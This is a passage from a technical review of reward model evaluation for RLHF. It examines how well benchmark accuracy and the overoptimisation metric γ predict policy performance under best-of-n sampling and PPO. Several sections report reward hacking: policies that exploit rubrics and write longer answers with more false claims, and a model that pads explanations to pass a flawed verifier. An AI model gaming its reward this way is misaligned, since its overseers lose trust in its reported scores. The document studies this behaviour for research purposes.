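Accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, and most test pairs consist of fairly ordinary answers. Optimisation gives nearly all the weight to the answers the reward model ranks highest. Two reward models that make the same number of mistakes can therefore produce very different policies, depending on whether the mistakes are among the ordinary answers or the top-ranked ones.

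Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, illustrate this with a proxy that ranks every answer correctly except within one group, where it reverses the order. Suppose that group is either the best 30% of answers or the worst 30%. In both cases the proxy misorders a pair only when both answers come from the reversed group. That is 9% of pairs, so its accuracy is 91%. The table below gives the chance that the answer each proxy selects in best-of-n sampling is truly better than an ordinary answer from the same policy.

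| Answers sampled | Best 30% in reverse order | Worst 30% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% |
| 64 | 72% | 98% |
| 1,024 | 70% | 99.9% |

If a reward model ranks the best answers in reverse order, best-of-n sampling increasingly picks the worst of those good answers, so more sampling eventually makes the result worse. If it instead reverses the order of the worst answers, the errors do almost no harm, because best-of-n sampling hardly ever selects those answers.

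Zhang and colleagues analysed KL-penalised reinforcement learning and found the same asymmetry. In their calculations, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence. Such a proxy must also never give a poor answer a top score, because their theory makes the proxy score depend only on true quality. A reward model that overrates long answers doesn't meet this condition, because it gives a padded answer the same score as an excellent one.

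Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea with rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer recommends urgent imaging. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. They used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers. To refine the rubrics, they had GPT-4.1 compare two answers and add criteria that separated them. For some rubrics, both answers came from a strong model, and for others, both came from a weaker one.

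The rubrics refined on weaker answers were slightly more accurate on pairs of ordinary answers, 67.9% against 66.7%. Those refined on stronger answers were more accurate on pairs of good answers, 45.8% against 42.2%. Accuracy can fall below 50% here because ties counted as errors. The stronger-answer rubrics produced better policies, which beat a fixed reference model 36.8% of the time on general prompts, against 33.5% for those trained with the other rubrics.

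The pattern isn't perfect. Refining on four more varied pairs of strong answers, rather than four less varied ones, lowered accuracy on good answers from 49.2% to 47.9%, yet the policy's win rate rose from 38.7% to 39.7%. With 1,000 test prompts, differences this small could be chance. Longer training runs in medicine and finance gave clearer evidence: policies trained with unrefined rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

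Policies can exploit rubrics too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on what an answer should contain and only 8.6% on what it should avoid. After training, policies met 42.5% of the items on what to contain, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the items on what to avoid. Their answers also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims, although this doesn't prove the imbalance was the cause.

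### How much harm a small average error can do

Worst-case theory supports the same argument. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Later work quantifies the risk for best-of-n sampling.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's error as ε, the root mean square difference between proxy and true reward over the policy's ordinary answers. It proves that when best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest proxy reward from n samples, the harm from overoptimisation can reach about ε√n, ignoring constants and logarithms, because the whole error may be concentrated in a few answers. Suppose that 99% of answers have exactly the right score and 1% have a score that is 0.5 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. The root mean square error is only 0.05, but a sample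 of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer, and best-of-n sampling may well choose it.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use pairwise error instead, which is closer to what benchmarks measure. It is the share of pairs that the proxy gets wrong when both answers come from the original policy, with ties counted as half. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as probable as before, so it can magnify the effect of these errors at most n times. The policy's true win rate against ordinary answers is therefore below the win rate according to the proxy by at most

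n × pairwise error

With 16 samples and a reward model that is 99% accurate, the gap is at most 16 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the limit reaches 100 points with only ten samples, so it no longer constrains the gap. Few reward models are accurate enough for the limit to be very useful at the sample sizes in these experiments.

Sriraman and Block also show that the loss in true reward, as opposed to win rate, can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is close to zero. But their proof makes the loss large by making the rewards themselves large. As the error shrinks, the loss the proof guarantees becomes a smaller fraction of the attainable reward, so it would barely affect the normalised drop ratio. All these results describe what could happen under the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a developer can't use them to predict how a particular reward model will behave.

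### Evidence from ordinary reward models

Wen and colleagues show that equally accurate reward models can produce different policies, but their setting is artificial. They flipped labels at random, whereas human errors may follow a pattern, such as consistently favouring longer answers. Gao and colleagues worried that proxies might share the gold model's mistakes, and that worry is stronger here because all the reward models in the main experiments came from the same 8-billion-parameter base and largely the same data.

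The researchers then varied the reward models in more natural ways. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when they varied the amount of training data than when they varied the size and type of the base model. They suggest this was because the models trained on different amounts of data were too close in accuracy. They also tested published reward models with best-of-32 sampling, using GPT-4o to grade the answers to a set of chat questions. More accurate reward models again tended to do better, but results varied considerably among models of similar accuracy.

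*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between two generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks; on pairs from RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 87.9% and 88.5%. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

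Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the explanations that reward models write when comparing replies. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly chooses the kinder reply, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such judgements can learn to write lists instead of becoming kinder. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

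Across the reward models used to train policies, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark. Counting a reward model's choice as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, there were few reward models, and their accuracies on one benchmark all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to have predicted much. The stricter measure also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge the reasons, and doesn't apply to reward models that output only a number.

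Accuracy still has some value as a filter. Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes revised versions of accuracy that account for how much each wrong ranking harms training.

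## The degree of overoptimisation as a single number

A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts a policy's performance, so Kim and colleagues evaluate reward models by optimising against them. They draw many answers from a policy, use the reward model to choose among them, and track the true quality of the chosen answers as the number drawn grows. They summarise the resulting curve as a single number, γ, the degree of overoptimisation.

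### From 1,024 answers to a curve

The prompts come from MATH500, a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems with known answers. The policy writes 1,024 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them all. For each n up to 1,024, the researchers take the highest-scoring of n solutions and record its true reward. In one version, the true reward is the score from a gold model; in the other, it is correctness (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The average over the 500 problems gives one point on the curve for each n.

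Gao and colleagues estimated the points for smaller n without fresh samples, by averaging over every possible subset of size n from the full pool. In a random draw of 64 solutions from the 1,024, the top-ranked solution is included with probability 1/16, and best-of-64 sampling then picks it. The second-ranked solution is picked slightly less often, because the first must also be absent, and so on down the ranking. Weighting each solution's true reward by its chance of being picked gives the expected true reward of best-of-64 sampling.

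Kim and colleagues plot the points against x, the square root of the KL divergence, and fit Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, x(α − βx). With 1,024 samples the divergence is 5.93 nats, so x runs from 0 to about 2.44. They call the fitted curve for the gold model f and the one for the proxy g, and define

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

with both integrals running from 0 to k. The numerator is the area between the two curves, and the denominator is the area under f. The paper describes k as the largest KL divergence, but since x is the square root of the divergence, k should be 2.44. Integrating up to 5.93 would extend the curves to 35 nats, far beyond the data.

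### Which two curves γ compares

The definition doesn't specify what the proxy's curve, g, shows. It could be the reward model's own score for the solutions it picks, with f as the true reward of those same solutions. These are the two curves in the usual overoptimisation plot, and γ would then measure how much the reward model overestimates the solutions it picks. Alternatively, both curves could show true reward, with f for solutions picked by the gold model or a perfect checker of correctness, and g for solutions picked by the reward model under test. γ would then measure how much quality the developer loses by selecting with that reward model instead.

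The published values fit the second reading much better. Reward models have arbitrary zero points and units, so an area between a reward model's own scores and a percentage of correct answers could be almost any number. Yet when correctness is the ground truth, all 14 reward models that Kim and colleagues tested have γ between 0.35 and 1.02. γ also falls almost linearly as best-of-64 accuracy rises. For solutions written by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy trained for mathematics, the reward model with the lowest γ (0.416) reaches 56.2% accuracy, one in the middle (0.752) reaches 39.4%, and the one with the highest γ (0.994) reaches 26.2%. A line fitted through all 14 gives an accuracy of about 26% at a γ of 1 and about 76% at a γ of 0. On the second reading, a γ of 1 would mean a random pick and a γ of 0 would mean perfect selection, and these accuracies are plausible for both.

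On the first reading, the formula would also be a poor choice for g, because Gao and colleagues tried to model the proxy's own scores and couldn't find a satisfactory fit. A γ based on those scores would also penalise harmless errors. For example, the proxy in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that is off only by a constant could have a very large γ on the first reading, although its γ is 0 on the second.

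The rest of this section therefore takes both curves to show true reward. Perfect selection should never do worse than selection with the proxy, so g lies below f and the formula simplifies to

γ = 1 − (area under g) / (area under f)

A γ of 0.4 means that selecting answers with the reward model gives 60% of the attainable improvement over all amounts of optimisation up to 1,024 samples. If γ is 1, selection brings no improvement on average, and if γ is above 1, it makes the answers worse on average.

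Other researchers measure the same loss at a single n. The normalised drop ratio from the previous section is g/f at one amount of optimisation, and γ is an average of 1 − g/f weighted by f(x). *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the difference f − g, with correctness as the truth. This is the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, minus the share for which the verifier selects a correct answer.

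This measure only works if both curves start at the original policy's level. Suppose a random pick is right 26% of the time, a reward model raises this to 46%, and perfect selection raises it to 76%. The reward model achieves 20 of the 50 available points, so it has lost 60% of the possible gain. Dividing the 30-point shortfall by the full 76% would make the loss look like only 39%. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the reward at x = 0 as 0.

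### Values and cost

Kim and colleagues tested published reward models instead of training their own from a gold model. Nine score whole solutions and five are process reward models. They used one of the process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B, as the gold model because it gave the best results with best-of-64 sampling. They measured γ with solutions from two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table lists half of the reward models.

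| Reward model | γ against gold reward (MetaMATH) | γ against correctness (MetaMATH) | γ against correctness (Llama3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B (gold model) | 0 | 0.416 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.307 | 0.457 | 0.349 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.510 | 0.598 | 0.540 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 0.548 | 0.661 | 0.598 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.663 | 0.752 | 0.736 |
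| beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1.018 |

Most of these values are high. The median reward model has a γ of about 0.76 when measured against correctness on MetaMATH's solutions, so it achieves only about a quarter of what perfect selection would. Larger models don't always have a lower γ, since the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model has a higher one than the 7-billion-parameter version. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in the last row is useless for selecting MetaMATH's solutions, and it is slightly worse than a random pick with Llama3's.

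Measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring 512,000 solutions, 1,024 for each of 500 problems. The policy generates the solutions only once, but each of the 14 reward models has to score all of them, which comes to about 7 million scores per policy. RewardBench needs about 6,000 scores per reward model.

γ is also dearer than some of the outcomes it might predict. A developer who wants to know how a reward model performs with best-of-64 sampling on these problems can find out with 32,000 scores, a sixteenth of the cost of γ. Kim and colleagues' case for γ is more general. They argue that results with a single optimisation method may not carry over to another, and that overoptimisation reflects both how well a reward model matches what people want and what kind of learning signal it gives the policy. The argument is persuasive only if γ also predicts the results of other methods, such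 as PPO.

### Different curves with the same γ

Kim and colleagues interpret a higher γ as a greater tendency for reward to degrade as optimisation continues. But γ depends only on the area under the curve, and that area can be small even if the curve never falls.

A constructed example shows this. Suppose perfect selection follows f = x(1 − 0.1x). Reward model A follows x(0.8 − 0.3x), which rises quickly at first and then declines. Reward model B follows 0.313x, which rises slowly but steadily. A third reward model assigns scores at random, so its curve stays at 0. The table gives the true reward of the selected answers.

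| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 0.73 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Reward model A | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Reward model B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reward model A is overoptimised in the ordinary sense, because its curve peaks at 0.53 with about 15 samples and then loses two thirds of that gain. B's curve never declines, yet B has the same γ. A is the better choice for a developer who takes 4 samples and B for one who takes 64, and the two are equal at about 37. The random scorer has the highest γ, although selecting with it never makes answers worse.

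The algebra explains why A and B come out equal. The area under x(α − βx) from 0 to k is

(k²/2) × (α − (2k/3)β)

and with k = 2.436 the second factor is α − 1.62β. This combination is 0.313 for both reward models, since 0.8 − 1.62 × 0.3 is about 0.313. Two reward models have the same γ whenever they agree on α − 1.62β, however much α and β differ. Gao and colleagues associated the two constants with different faults: a low α with noise that weakens selection from the start, and a high β with the later decline. γ adds the two faults together at a fixed rate of exchange.

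That rate depends on the maximum number of samples in the experiment. If Kim and colleagues had stopped at 64 samples, the factor would have been 1.19 instead of 1.62, and γ would have been 0.50 for A and 0.64 for B. With 60,000 samples, as in Gao and colleagues' longest experiment, the factor would have been 2.11, and γ would have been 0.79 for A and 0.60 for B. The limit of 1,024 samples is therefore part of the definition, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two reward models.

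Large values of n also count heavily towards γ within the range that Kim and colleagues use. In this example, 44% of the area under f lies beyond n = 64 and only 34% lies below n = 16. A reward model can therefore perform well at the sample sizes most developers use and still have a poor γ because of its results at several hundred samples.

### Uninformative and exploitable reward models

A reward model can have a high γ because its scores carry little information about quality, or because optimisation finds answers that the reward model badly overrates. Uninformative scores waste effort, but optimising towards overrated answers can make the policy worse than it was at the start, and the harm grows as the developer optimises harder.

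Plain noise causes only the first. Under the normal noise model from the previous section, best-of-n sampling keeps the same share of the perfect gain at every n. That share equals the correlation between proxy score and true reward, so γ is 1 minus the correlation. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated this with 20,000 trials per point. With a correlation of 0.5, selection kept 50.2% of the perfect gain even at n = 4,096. Such a reward model has a γ of about 0.5 and no decline. Under the same assumptions, it would order 67% of ordinary answer pairs correctly, and a reward model with 75% accuracy would have a γ of 0.29. γ would then be accuracy in another form, and the half a million inferences used to measure it would be wasted. It can add information beyond accuracy only when a reward model's errors don't follow this noise model.

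Uninformative scorers behave the same way with real answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) took 32 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model to each of 512 grade-school maths problems and used deliberately damaged versions of a correct checker to choose among them. A random pick was right 20.9% of the time, and perfect selection was right 77.2% of the time.

| Checker | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Share of the possible gain lost |
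|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 0.43 |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | 0.86 |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | 1.00 |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | 0.99 |

The last column shows what γ would be if it covered only n = 32. It reaches 1 for a checker no better than a coin flip, yet none of these checkers lowered accuracy below that of picking an answer at random. The losses also depend on how the checker is used. When Hou trained the model with the 10% version as its reward, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from training with the correct checker, while selection kept only 57%. Hou's explanation is that training averages the errors over many answers, while selection relies on the single highest score.

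Some of the high values in Kim and colleagues' table probably reflect missing information too. The reward model beaver-7b-v2.0-reward was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences collected for research on safe RLHF, not for judging mathematics. Its best-of-64 accuracy with MetaMATH's solutions is 29.6%, slightly above the estimated 26% for a random pick, and its γ is 0.970. This suggests that it learned little about mathematics, rather than that the policy exploited its weaknesses. Kim and colleagues also point out that two of the reward models, internlm2-7b-reward and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, were designed to prevent reward hacking. The first has one of the lower values, 0.598, but ArmoRM's 0.782 is above the median. This doesn't prove that the precautions failed, because ArmoRM may resist exploitation and still be poor at judging mathematics.

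The two faults can also lead to quite different results in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. The model cites features of the request, such as the user's role, and a program computes exactly whether those features determined the decision, so the researchers could train with a flawed reward while tracking the true one.

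One flawed reward checked only whether the model named the right decision. It scored the worse of two explanations higher in 50.4% of test pairs, which is about chance. Nearly every answer soon earned full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and its true reward fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. Another reward checked whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision. It was far more accurate, scoring the worse explanation higher in only 20.8% of pairs, but an explanation that cites every feature always passes this test. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. Its flawed reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871.

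The better judge therefore did more damage than the uninformative one. With only 96 test episodes, the difference between 0.667 and 0.714 is uncertain. The amount of damage varied considerably when the researchers repeated the experiment in other settings, but the same kinds of failure recurred. To predict these failures, Arunkumar and colleagues report two numbers before training: how often a reward scores the worse answer higher, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. They also do a short trial run to see how often the reward reaches its maximum.

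Reporting the fitted constants α and β for each reward model would allow a similar separation for γ without further measurements, and would distinguish A from B. The number of samples at which true reward peaks would also distinguish them. Khalaf and colleagues call this number the hacking threshold and propose that developers use it as their setting. It is about 15 for A, and B has no such threshold within the range. One of the four curve shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe falls and then rises, and a single area can't distinguish that shape from the others either.

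### Gold reward or correctness

γ also depends on what counts as the truth. Selecting with the gold model and then judging the result by the gold model's own score is perfect by definition, so the gold model's γ against gold reward is 0. Against correctness it is 0.416 with MetaMATH's solutions and 0.435 with Llama3's. The model that defines the truth in one column therefore misses over 40% of the possible improvement in the next.

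This affects the other reward models' values. With MetaMATH's solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B achieves 54% of the attainable gain in correctness and the gold model 58%, so Qwen's model does 93% as well as the gold model. Judged by gold reward, it does only 69% as well. The gold model overrates some solutions, and selecting by its score favours them, which raises f. A reward model that doesn't share these errors gets less gold reward as a result. Sharing them would instead increase a model's gold reward, which is a real possibility here because the developers of both models started from Qwen2.5-Math.

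With Llama3's solutions, Qwen's model has a γ of 0.349 against correctness, better than the gold model's 0.435. But in Kim and colleagues' results for best-of-64 sampling with the same policy, the gold model has the higher accuracy, at 55.0% to 52.8%. Judging by the other 13 reward models, an accuracy of 55.0% should correspond to a γ of about 0.30. The gold model's accuracy would have to drop sharply beyond 64 samples to give a γ of 0.435, though the published value may instead be an error. So it is uncertain whether Qwen's model is better than the gold model here.

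The values against gold reward for Llama3 need even more caution. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold model, γ against gold reward is 0.567 times γ against correctness, to within rounding. Two separate measurements wouldn't give such a constant ratio. The pattern would arise if both sets of values came from the same curves but only one set was measured relative to the original policy's level, which changes the denominator of γ but not the numerator. Whatever the cause, the two sets aren't independent evidence. The values against gold reward are also hard to believe because the 1.4-billion-parameter model that selects no better than chance has a γ of only 0.577.

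Independent tests confirm that the gold model is fallible. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested it under the name Skywork-PRM-7B on ProcessBench, which requires a reward model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. It scored 42.1, against 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. With best-of-8 sampling on seven sets of problems, it averaged 64.8%, against 67.6% for Qwen's model and 66.2% for taking the most common answer. The researchers work on the Qwen team, so they were comparing their own model with a rival. They also multiplied the step scores, whereas Kim and colleagues took the geometric mean. Even with these caveats, a reward model that can do worse than a majority vote is a weak standard for judging which answers are correct.

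Correctness is a better standard, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct answers from a strong mathematical model and found such errors in a substantial share of them, more often on harder problems. On ProcessBench items of this kind taken from MATH, the source of MATH500, Qwen's model caught the error in 68.1% and the gold model in 26.6%. If a reward model correctly marks down one of these solutions and picks one with sound reasoning but a slip in the last line, its γ against correctness gets worse, even though it has judged the reasoning well. A low γ therefore indicates that a reward model finds right answers, whereas a process reward model is meant to judge the steps.

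No program can check correctness for most of what people ask of language models, so the only options are a gold model or human judges. Aouad and colleagues, whose prompts range well beyond mathematics, still used a gold model in 2026. Theirs has 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the one Kim and colleagues used.

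## Does the degree of overoptimisation predict how well the policy performs?

Because γ takes a lot of compute to measure, it is useful only if it predicts something a developer couldn't find out with less. Kim and colleagues compared the γ of 14 public reward models with the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO, and found that reward models with a lower γ gave better results with both. The PPO results matter more, because γ is measured using best-of-n sampling. They suggest that developers can use γ to tell poor reward models from good ones, but not that they can use it to rank the good ones.

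### Why mathematics, and why γ

Kim and colleagues see two possible reasons why existing benchmarks predict a policy's performance so poorly. The benchmarks may be badly designed, or people may disagree so much about what makes a good answer that no reward model could satisfy them all. In mathematics everyone prefers a correct answer, so a failure there points to the benchmark's design rather than to disagreement.

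Kim and colleagues preferred to evaluate reward models by γ rather than by the policy's final performance, because optimisation methods differ in what they require of a reward model. Best-of-n sampling keeps only the top-scoring answer, so it requires a precise ranking. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so they argue that a stable learning signal matters more for PPO than a strict ranking.

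However, γ is calculated entirely from best-of-n sampling and does not measure how a policy learns. In *GRAM* (2025), reinforcement learning exploited reward models more than best-of-n sampling did. A reward model with a low γ could therefore still fail under PPO, and finding out how often that happens requires training runs.

### The experiment

Kim and colleagues tested all 14 reward models with best-of-64 sampling, using the same two policies as for γ. The problems came from MATH500 and from Gaokao-math, a set of 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, translated into English and rewritten so they are no longer multiple choice.

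For PPO, they trained the policies on 30,000 problems from the MetaMATH dataset for two passes and tested them only on MATH500. They didn't have the resources to train with every reward model. Process reward models also need solutions split into steps, and Llama3-8B-Instruct didn't reliably produce that format. They therefore trained MetaMATH-Mistral-7B with ten reward models, three of them process reward models, and Llama3-8B-Instruct with nine that score whole solutions.

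The table gives results for six reward models with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. γ is measured against correctness, and the other columns show the percentage of problems solved.

| Reward model | γ | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 56.2 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.457 | 52.8 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 0.598 | 46.0 | 20.8 | 29.4 |
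| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.782 | 37.8 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 0.801 | 35.6 | 12.6 | 29.2 |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.994 | 26.2 | 8.2 | 26.0 |

Kim and colleagues report a high r² between γ and both best-of-64 results and an r² above 0.7 for PPO. They conclude that γ is a strong indicator of a reward model's performance.

### Best-of-64 on MATH500 is nearly the same measurement

The closest agreement is between γ and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, with an r² of 0.99 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and 0.95 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, calculated from the published tables. This is hardly a prediction, because γ summarises the curve of accuracy against the amount of selection, and best-of-64 accuracy is one point on that curve, with the same policy, problems and definition of truth.

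The algebra shows how much the two overlap. Under the fitted formula, x(α − βx), γ depends on a reward model's curve only through α − 1.62β. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, so x is √3.17, or 1.78, and the gain in accuracy is proportional to

α − 1.78β

The two combinations are almost identical, and at 37 samples they would match exactly. If the formula fitted perfectly, best-of-37 accuracy would then rank reward models exactly as γ does, with one twenty-eighth as many solutions to score. In practice it would be noisier because it uses fewer solutions. An r² of 0.99 therefore confirms that the formula fits these curves well, but it can't show that γ predicts anything beyond them.

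Gaokao-math is a somewhat better test because the problems are new. The r² is 0.89 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and 0.82 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so a reward model that is good at picking solutions to one set of problems is usually good at picking them for a harder set too. However, the test still uses best-of-64 sampling with the same policies, so these figures don't show whether γ also predicts the results of training.

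They also don't show that a developer needs γ, because best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 can predict performance instead and takes much less compute. The table compares the two predictors, again using calculations from the published results.

| Result to predict | Reward models | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 on Gaokao-math, MetaMATH | 14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-64 on Gaokao-math, Llama3 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
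| PPO on MATH500, MetaMATH | 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| PPO on MATH500, Llama3 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

A single best-of-n score, which takes less compute, does as well as γ or better on Gaokao-math, and γ does slightly better on PPO. With nine or ten reward models, differences of 0.03 and 0.10 are too small to mean much. These results don't show that γ captures anything about the learning signal that the best-of-n score misses.

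### What ten PPO runs can show

If γ and PPO accuracy were unrelated, an r² of at least 0.75 over ten reward models would turn up in about one in a thousand such experiments. But the strength of the relation is very uncertain, with the usual 95% confidence interval for r² running from about 0.27 to 0.94.

A few weak reward models account for much of the correlation, as in the benchmark figures from Malik and colleagues discussed earlier. Leaving out the three with the highest γ reduces r² from 0.75 to 0.48 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, and leaving out the worst two reduces it from 0.82 to 0.57 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Only seven reward models remain in each case, so an r² of 0.48 could easily be chance.

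The PPO scores are also close together. For MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, they range from 26.0% to 30.2%, a difference of 21 problems out of 500. With the same ten reward models, best-of-64 accuracy ranges from 26.2% to 56.2%. A 0.1 decrease in γ is associated with a gain of only about 0.6 points in PPO accuracy, or three problems.

A score near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. All the policies faced the same problems, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together, and the standard error of the difference between two scores depends on how many problems one policy solves and the other doesn't. It is about 1.4 points if the two policies disagree on 10% of the problems, and 2.0 if they disagree on 20%. If each policy had faced a different set of 500 problems, it would be 2.8 points, and even the best and worst policies would be hard to tell apart.

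Kim and colleagues don't report how often their policies disagree, but testing them all on the same problems seems to have removed much of the noise. The standard deviation of the ten scores is only 1.4 points, less than we would expect if ten copies of a single policy were tested on separate sets of problems. The 4.2-point gap between the best and worst policies is therefore probably real, but the 2-point gap between Eurus-RM-7b and ArmoRM may well be noise.

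Training also adds noise, since a second run with the same reward model and a different random seed would produce a different policy. Kim and colleagues give one PPO score per reward model and no error bars. Some of the Llama3 scores, such as 28.5%, are impossible in a single pass over 500 problems, so they may be averages over several passes, but that would reduce only the noise from sampling answers. Such comparisons can need a lot of repetition. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against learned rewards and pooled five training runs with 512 test episodes each, and its 95% interval for the change in success rate was still 3.4 points either way. Robot tasks may be noisier than mathematics problems, but that margin is nearly as large as the whole range of the MetaMATH scores.

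This kind of noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true relation between γ and PPO accuracy could be stronger than the measured one. The noise mainly makes it hard to rank similar reward models. Averaging over groups of models reduces the noise, and the values of γ fall into three clearly separated groups.

| γ | MetaMATH: average PPO accuracy | Llama3: average PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 29.7% (3 reward models) | 29.2% (2) |
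| 0.73 to 0.86 | 28.3% (4) | 27.8% (5) |
| Above 0.88 | 26.7% (3) | 25.4% (2) |

For both policies, γ orders the groups correctly but gives little guidance within them. In the middle MetaMATH group, Eurus-RM-7b has both the highest γ and the best PPO score. In the top Llama3 group, internlm2-20b-reward has a higher γ than the 7-billion-parameter version (0.598 against 0.540), yet its policy scores better (29.4% against 28.9%). A developer could reasonably use γ to rule out the reward models in the bottom row, but would need other evidence to choose among those in the top row.

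All of these figures use γ measured against correctness. When γ is measured against the gold model instead, its r² with PPO accuracy for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B falls to 0.61. The drop is due to the gold model, whose γ is 0 by definition although its policy only tied for second place. Excluding it raises r² to 0.77, which suggests that γ can still work when a good gold model is used in place of correctness. But Kim and colleagues chose this gold model because it was the best at picking correct solutions, and a developer with no way to check correctness couldn't choose one on that basis.

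### How hard the PPO runs pushed

The narrow range of scores may also mean that training changed the policy too little to test a measure of overoptimisation. The published tables don't include the policy's score before reinforcement learning. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), the paper that MetaMATH-Mistral-7B comes from, reports that the policy solved 28.6% of the full MATH test set at that stage. PPO raised this to 31.3% with a reward model that scored whole solutions and to 33.0% with one that scored each step.

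The best of the ten runs by Kim and colleagues reached 30.2%. If their policy also started near 28.6%, half of the runs made it slightly worse and none improved it by more than about 2 points. The comparison is rough, because MATH500 is a tenth of the full test set and the two papers may have sampled answers differently. But *Math-Shepherd* found that the subset and the full set give similar results.

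One of the 14 reward models, math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm, comes from the same project and has a middling γ of 0.757, but Kim and colleagues didn't train a policy with it. In *Math-Shepherd*, a process reward model of the same kind produced the 4.4-point gain, to 33.0%. That is apparently more than any reward model achieved in Kim and colleagues' runs, including two with a γ below 0.46. How a developer runs PPO can therefore matter at least as much as a large difference in γ.

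The correlation is limited evidence about γ because the PPO training was weak. Much of the area that γ measures lies at high values of n, where strong selection may find answers that the reward model badly overrates. The equivalent failure in PPO is a policy that improves at first and then collapses, as the policy trained with RRM-32B did in the experiments by Lai and colleagues. None of the PPO scores in either set is close to a collapse. Under this gentle training, γ predicted which reward models help a little and which do slight harm. Whether it predicts which ones fail under prolonged training remains untested.

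### Evidence from other training experiments

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison of γ with PPO results, either with newer policies or with another training method. Several have trained policies with a range of reward models, but they compared the outcomes with measures other than γ.

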